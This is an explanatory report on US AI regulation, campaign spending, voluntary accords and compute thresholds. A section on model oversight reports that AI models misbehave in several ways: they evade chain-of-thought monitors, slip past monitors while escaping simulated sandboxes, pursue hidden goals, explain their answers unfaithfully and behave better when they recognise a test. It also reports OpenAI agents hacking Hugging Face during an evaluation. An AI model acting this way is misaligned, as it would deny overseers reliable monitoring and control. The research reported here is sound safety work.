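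Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates had won, with two races still undecided, when NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* appeared. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Election filings show lower totals, partly because they only run to 20 October, two weeks before the vote. The table shows some of the races in which the two networks spent the most or opposed each other.

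| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future's network: $8.3 million against Alex Bores. Public First's: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost, 35% to 39% |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future's network: $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz in the primary. Public First's: nearly $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a linked group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
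| California, House seat | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | Public First's network: more than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is less impressive because many of the candidates it backed held safe seats. If each of its 48 candidates had already had a 90% chance of winning, about 43 would have won without its help. Public First's 59% success rate may reflect harder races as much as worse campaigning.

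The Bores race was the closest thing to a direct test. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him for regulating AI. But Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. Fortune (2026) also reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg. Bores's defeat is therefore weak evidence that Leading the Future's money decided the result. OpenAI employees objected to the campaign so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million.

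In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This result does not show that the industry's money failed or that Public First's money worked. Both networks supported candidates from both parties and had largely withdrawn by the general election. AI groups spent about three-quarters of their money on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. A national swing to the Democrats would also have helped many of Public First's candidates without its spending.

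Graham's defeat is more informative. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that the Republican lost despite $4.8 million in late spending, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. But much of the public anger at the industry was about data centres and electricity bills, and a voter who opposes a data centre may have no opinion on safety audits.

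Money does not reliably buy a politician's agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Such spending may make legislators more cautious, but filings don't record that effect, and a legislator who quietly drops a bill after watching the campaign against Bores leaves no evidence of having done so.

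Even after such an election, opponents of regulation are in a strong position, because they can stop a bill by winning at just one stage. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats need votes from at least four Republicans, and they then need President Trump's signature.

### State laws from SB 1047 to SB 315

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to hire an auditor every year and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Because three of the biggest AI companies opposed the bill, it is hard to believe opponents' claim that it was an attempt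 at regulatory capture by the big AI companies.

SB 1047 is the best-documented case of a company's advice changing the text of an AI bill. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to Wiener asking for several changes, including removing a proposed new regulator and penalties for developers whose models had not yet caused harm. In August, legislators removed the regulator and greatly narrowed those penalties. They also deleted a provision that would have made it a crime to make false safety statements to the state. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

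Newsom vetoed it anyway on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53, which Wiener wrote and Newsom signed a year after the veto, follows that advice closely. An earlier version also required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

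New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced much of the bill with language from California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
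| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of the training compute | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

Both states kept the requirement to publish a safety plan, and New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Both gave up the power to penalise a developer for releasing a model that was too dangerous, probably the provision developers had most reason to fear. The fines also fell sharply. For a model that cost $1 billion in compute, SB 1047 would have capped the fine at $100 million, a hundred times California's present limit. Leading the Future later said it supported the RAISE Act, even while campaigning against Bores, according to a CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

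Illinois has since adopted a requirement for outside audits, one of the provisions lost in California and New York. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so.

### Federal pre-emption

While states were passing these laws, technology companies and the Trump administration were trying to override them. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. To win votes, senators cut it to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding, according to The Markup (2025). The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to use that year's defence bill to override state AI laws also failed.

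Trump then acted without Congress. Besides setting up the task force to sue states, he used his December 2025 executive order to tell the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny some broadband funding to the states that had passed them, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still needed Congress to act.

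In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan offered a compromise. Their draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have needed an independent audit every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the fines at up to $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost 30 times California's maximum. Unions and safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that restricting the states would be "a generational mistake".

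The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which bases developers' duties on their size. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor, although Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the election Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's agreement. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses when the present Congress ends.

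Pre-emption has become much less attractive to the industry with each attempt. In 2025 companies might have escaped state rules for ten years without having to accept federal ones. Under Trahan's version they would have to accept national audits and would get little relief from state rules, because California could still set stricter rules than Congress.

### The White House accord

The White House has preferred voluntary measures. It dropped the idea of compulsory reviews for frontier models, then drafted an order to ask developers for 90 days of early access. The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 reduced this to at most 30 days and ruled out any licensing requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

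On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board is to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

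On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls, and the board committees "will aim" to have met to review compliance, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but judging the audit will be much harder because, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, the accord provides no common testing method or auditor.

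Supporters can argue that commitments like these prepare the way for law. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A good precedent is the May 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The following year, California and New York required large developers to do so. By then legislators could see that the duty was workable, and companies that already met it had little reason to object. The accord could similarly make it easier to require audits, because auditors would gain the experience with frontier models that they would need under the FRONTIER Act. But the precedent also suggests that laws based on voluntary promises may require little more than companies already do.

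Critics think the promises take the place of law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this kind of bargain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies regulate themselves just enough that campaigning for a law isn't worth the effort. Suppose a law would be worth $10 billion to the public and the campaign to pass it would cost $3 billion, for a net gain of $7 billion. If companies voluntarily provide $8 billion of the benefit, the law would add only $2 billion, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody will pay for it.

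The public comes out $1 billion ahead in this example, so replacing a law with a promise can be a good deal, unless the companies do less once the campaign has disbanded. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where environmental groups had more members, which suggests that companies keep such promises best while the threat of a law remains. The accord's signatories face that threat now. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded information about safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Democrats have promised investigations. Nothing in the accord would stop a company from choosing a less demanding auditor if the pressure fades after January.

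### Why bills become weaker

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, thinks American AI rules are light because of the industry's lobbying, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The order of events in California partly supports her view, since Anthropic asked for specific changes to SB 1047 and legislators made several of them a month later.

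A legislator could also have weakened SB 1047 in good faith, without being lobbied. Some of those changes were improvements. An early version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, but nobody had reliable tests for that at the time. Legislators replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already understood. Independent experts also disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it.

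Poor drafting explains only part of what happened. Newsom rejected SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, then signed SB 53, whose main duties also apply only to the largest models. His veto message therefore probably didn't give all his reasons, and another was plausibly concern for an industry based in California. New York's wish to match California's law is a good reason to use the same definitions but a weaker reason to cut the maximum fine by 90%, because a developer can obey both laws just as easily if their fines differ.

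Trump seems to have needed little persuasion. He refused to sign an earlier version of the June order, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that the order must not endanger its lead, according to Republic World's *Trump Signs AI Security Order Targeting Frontier Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google*. Company influence still plays a part in such agreement, because donors help to elect officials and executives advise them. But the White House does not always do what developers want. It barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order.

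Company influence probably mattered most when a company wanted to remove a clause that officials already doubted. The industry did badly on pre-emption, despite the president's support, because it needed Congress to pass a law. The Senate's 60-vote requirement makes it harder to pass a strict federal law on developers, but also harder to pass one overriding the state laws they oppose.

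## Why computing power is proposed as the point of control

Ideally, regulators would examine AI models directly to find dangerous ones. Many proposals focus on chips instead, mainly because nobody can yet do this reliably.

### What researchers can see inside a model

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can record every number the model computes while producing an answer, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. A large model may have 400 billion weights, or parameters. Few of them mean anything individually, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

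Interpretability researchers have made real progress in recovering the concepts. Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) describes training a second, simpler network to separate the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of "features". Many matched recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. When the researchers strengthened the bridge feature, the model brought the bridge into almost every answer, which showed that the feature affected its behaviour. But they estimated that finding all the features this way would take far more compute than it took to train the model.

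A year later, Lindsey and colleagues traced chains of features from question to answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum while separately working out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which was not how it had calculated the answer.

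Access to a model's internals can help an auditor. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with the weights and training data found the goal, while the team that could only question the model did not. However, an auditor who finds nothing in a real model, which may or may not have a hidden goal, cannot conclude that it has none. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model's release would need that assurance.

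### Written reasoning

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Because the steps are in ordinary language, a person or another model can check them for signs of trouble. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

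Written reasoning has been useful to monitors partly because a model that needs it to plan a complicated attack leaves a record that monitors can read. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute had warned in May that oversight might deteriorate. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than they had expected.

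In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a team that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported that better pre-training made models better at reasoning without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could both increase a model's control over what it wrote. These are only indirect measures of monitorability, but the team expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. OpenAI had been more optimistic in March 2026, when it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By November, its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the model was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

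Even a model that is not trying to hide anything may leave what influenced its answer out of its explanation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Researchers have since argued that this measure is too harsh, because a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test were faithful by other measures.

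Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a simulation by the UK institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought, possibly because the excuses in that reasoning were convincing. OpenAI did not explain the result or say how many records the comparison covered. But in other experiments, according to Exame, the written reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed.

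### Behaviour in tests

A regulator could test what a model does without examining its internals or reasoning. Tests are good at revealing danger. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, it was clear without interpretability research that they could hack. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because the model may know that it is being tested.

OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of runs in one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, its coding agent. These figures leave out suspicions the models didn't write down, but interpretability offers a way to look for those. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested made it misbehave more in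 some evaluations, which suggests that recognising tests had improved its scores.

This makes encouraging results hard to interpret. Anthropic's recent models score better on its automated measure of misalignment as they get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Larger models may behave better, or they may recognise more of the tests. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has raised this problem, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

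### The argument for controlling compute

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues give the standard case for compute-based oversight in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI developers need compute, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily copy and send across a border in seconds. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. The paper argues that compute is unusually easy to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies can produce it. A government could use its control over compute to see who is building large models, steer resources towards some developers and away from others, and enforce rules.

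Compute is easiest to defend as something quantifiable. A common estimate of the computation needed for pre-training is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens,

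C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25,

or about 10^26 FLOP. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The run therefore needs about 29,000 chips.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula's N should count only the parameters used. A model that uses 100 billion of its trillion parameters at a time takes about as much computation per token to train as one that uses all of its 100 billion parameters. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and other post-training, which a regulator would have to add. The estimates are still accurate enough to distinguish a frontier model from a small one, provided the developer reports N and D honestly.

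Those 29,000 chips would also be hard to hide. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. But Ansari points out that nobody can distinguish AI training from a climate simulation with a power meter, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Cloud companies can identify training more easily, because they know which chips a customer rents and how hard the chips are working. Software using such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

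*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Early tracking matters because chips have been hard to detect once they leave legal channels. Epoch AI's highest estimate for chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest.

Compute is only partly excludable. The US government can refuse to license a chip for export, though it cannot recall an open-weight model once it has been released. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute. If that is right, export controls have reduced China's supply without cutting it off. Renting also makes compute harder to control. A cloud company can check a customer's identity and refuse service, but the customer can divide the work among several providers, none of which sees the total.

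Concentrated supply is the property that holds up best in 2026. Almost every advanced chip outside China still depends on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. But this concentration may not last, and the more ambitious controls would take years to introduce. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Ansari cites an estimate of another four years for them to become widespread. Even if work began now, they would not be widespread until between 2032 and 2034, and China has strong reason to build up its own supply chain in the meantime.

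Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls on compute could invade privacy and concentrate power among those who run them. They suggest exempting small amounts of compute, which is sensible only if dangerous models need large amounts.

### The laws that use compute thresholds

Legislators have put the idea into practice through compute thresholds. Unlike a test, a threshold can trigger duties before training begins, because the developer already knows roughly how much compute the model will use. The table shows the main thresholds and how many chips would reach each in 100 days, under the assumptions above.

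| Threshold | Where it applies | What happens above it | Chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines on the AI Act | A model that generates text, speech, images or video generally counts as general-purpose | 29 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce it | 2,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | President Biden's October 2023 order, revoked in January 2025 | Developers had to report to the government | 29,000 |
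| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers have transparency duties, which are heavier for the largest companies | 29,000 |

A model above the European threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. SB 53 sets a fixed threshold, but a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The threshold counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

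Biden's order also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s at full speed, if its machines had fast enough connections. A reporting rule for clusters is easier to check than one for training runs, because the cluster is still there when an inspector arrives.

### How thresholds lose their meaning

The best evidence against fixed thresholds comes from Anthropic, a developer that supported one. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many had used considerably less. The figure includes post-training, according to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another participant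 replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since Kaplan said "most". Even so, a rule that applied only above 10^26 FLOP would have missed many of the year's strongest models.

California's SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10^26 threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. If McCandlish is right, the threshold failed in the first serious case of the kind the law was meant to address.

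The problem gets worse as developers find better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach the same level of ability falls about sixfold each year. The next table applies this rate to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column uses the H100's release price of $34,000 and ignores improvements in chips, which would make the decline steeper.

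| Years from now | FLOP needed | Chips for 100 days | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | $980 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | $160 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | $27 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | $4.6 million |

The computing power needed for the ability drops below the European threshold after about 15 months. After two years, the ability needs about 800 chips, close to the roughly 750 that a data centre can offer Chinese companies without a licence under the November rule on remote access.

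The sixfold figure is a past average and might not continue. It could rise if AI systems take over more of the research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluator METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace of efficiency gains also doubled, the table's two-year figures would apply after one year. However, the best methods do not reach everyone at once, because developers keep many of them secret.

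Training compute also leaves out the computing done when a model runs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had nearly identical results in pre-training, but o1 was far more capable because reinforcement learning had taught it to reason at length before answering. SB 53 would count the compute for that reinforcement learning, but not the compute used when a user lets the finished model reason for an hour or runs a thousand copies together.

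Distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the answers of a larger one, further reduces the computing power needed to reproduce an ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to further train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. If each example was 5,000 tokens long and the developers trained on the set twice, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 1,100 hours on a single chip. Alibaba's original training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the combined total was still well below the European threshold.

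New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's distillation would have cost a few thousand dollars at ordinary rental prices. A lower limit would cover such cases, but it would also apply to work by graduate students.

Developers could also spread a training run over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, especially if an international agreement gave someone a reason to hide it. Six such sites would be enough for the 10^26 example. Splitting the run this way would defeat a rule that applied only to very large data centres. But the run would still need at least as many chips, and probably more,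 because slow connections waste computing time. A complete register of chips would therefore still reveal that somebody had enough for the run.

These problems worry people who hoped to base an international agreement on compute. backslashN discusses a proposal called Plan A, under which developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough to exploit the algorithms, publishing them also helps people the inspectors aren't monitoring.

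### Can the rules keep up?

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish says this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-interest, though the extra burden would be small for a developer that already writes safety plans.

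Others have wanted to raise the European threshold. The training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed limit gradually covers more models. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommended raising the EU's limit to 10^26 for that reason and reviewing it regularly. They were mainly concerned about burdening developers whose models are no longer exceptional, while Anthropic is concerned about missing dangerous ones. Both problems are real, and no single threshold solves both. A threshold that kept pace with sixfold gains would fall to 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, and anyone with $27 million of chips could cross it.

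Applying the rules only to large companies avoids some of this, and California and New York already use a revenue test for their heavier duties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, goes further and argues that the law should focus on the company rather than the individual model, with a trigger such as the company's spending on AI research. This approach suits risks that arise inside a company before it releases anything. It is weaker against a small company or foreign group that copies a dangerous ability cheaply. A revenue test can also miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

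A limit based on total compute would catch that laboratory. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second each, they could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for more than 200 training runs of 10^26. Most of this compute goes to serving customers, running experiments and training many models, and a rule about the size of one run need not count any of it. But it clearly distinguishes OpenAI from a group that could barely afford a single run.

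Total compute also matters because research needs it. Kaplan attributes most recent progress to better algorithms but thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Developers find better algorithms by trying many ideas, and each trial requires chips, so the Claude figures don't imply that compute no longer matters. This argument applies mainly to developers at the frontier, because followers can use a leaked or published method without repeating the experiments.

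California may regulate research compute directly. In November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that include a power to cap the development of AI systems that design their own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could do this by limiting how much compute a company lets AI systems use for AI research. The legislature has not yet considered the plan. Such a cap would be harder to enforce than a limit on total chips, because a chip running an experiment looks much like one serving customers, so the state would need access to a company's internal records. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed in September to publish how it divides its compute, and outside evaluators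 could check such figures.

### Measuring ability instead

If compute is a poor proxy for ability, regulators might prefer to measure ability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki proposed using pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so a lower loss means a better model. Developers would agree on loss limits and promise not to pass each one until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. A METR employee quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers loss much better than compute alone because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips.

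Kaplan welcomed the data but pointed out that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from his reply, as reported by IT之家. The score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
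| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Limiting loss alone might also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and outside auditors working within the company. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model to help develop the next one.

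Comparing loss between companies is also awkward because they divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could report a comparable figure for its MAI-2 model only because the model uses OpenAI's tokens and Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data.

All these measures are closer than compute to what a regulator wants to know, but they require the developer's cooperation, because an outsider cannot calculate the loss of a model they cannot run. A government can still try to count chips when it distrusts the developer or the other government that holds them.

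### What compute says about danger

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a modest case for thresholds as a first filter to identify models worth examining more closely. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), objects that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work. The Claude figures support Hooker's objection to fixed numbers. They are weaker evidence against using a threshold as a filter, because a filter can miss some models and still be useful if regulators have other ways to find them.

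An organization's computing power indicates how many copies of a model it could run. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example could run the finished model as well as train it. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 8 × 10^11 for a model with 400 billion parameters. If the chips work only a quarter as efficiently as in training, and each copy produces 50 tokens a second, they could run about 70,000 copies at once. A government concerned about automated hacking or AI-driven research would want to know who has that capacity.

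But the same number of chips could train a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon or one that helps. A small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot, which is why Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Regulators also can't tell from compute whether a thief could steal a model's weights, or whether the model behaves differently when it is being watched.

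Counting chips can at least set an upper limit on what someone could have trained, provided the count is nearly complete. If a register missed 5,000 H100s, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, six times the European threshold.

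## How the location of an AI chip can be verified

A register of AI chips goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a chip without telling the regulator. Proposals to check where chips are after a sale are mainly a response to the smuggling of chips into China. Nobody has measured this smuggling well.

### How many chips reach China illegally

In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave two reasons why AI chips are easy to smuggle. First, most come from factories abroad, which American police cannot easily reach. Second, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, so a smuggler has several chances to buy it. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million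 to China with papers meant for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 466,000 smuggled chips reached China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many were newer than the H100, so the estimate is equivalent to 660,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, by counting chips that left legal channels and by counting chips on sale in China.

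For the first count, Epoch AI listed every public allegation of smuggling it could find, which together covered about 157,000 chips. Two cases account for most of those chips. Prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers that Epoch AI thinks held about 80,000 chips. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

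That increase matters more than anything else in the model. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of smuggling, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. It based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

The second count multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, but Epoch AI's range for annual sales per seller is much wider, from about 200 chips to 12,000. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first count. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, but the counts aren't independent, because both rely on investigative journalism and probably include some of the same chips.

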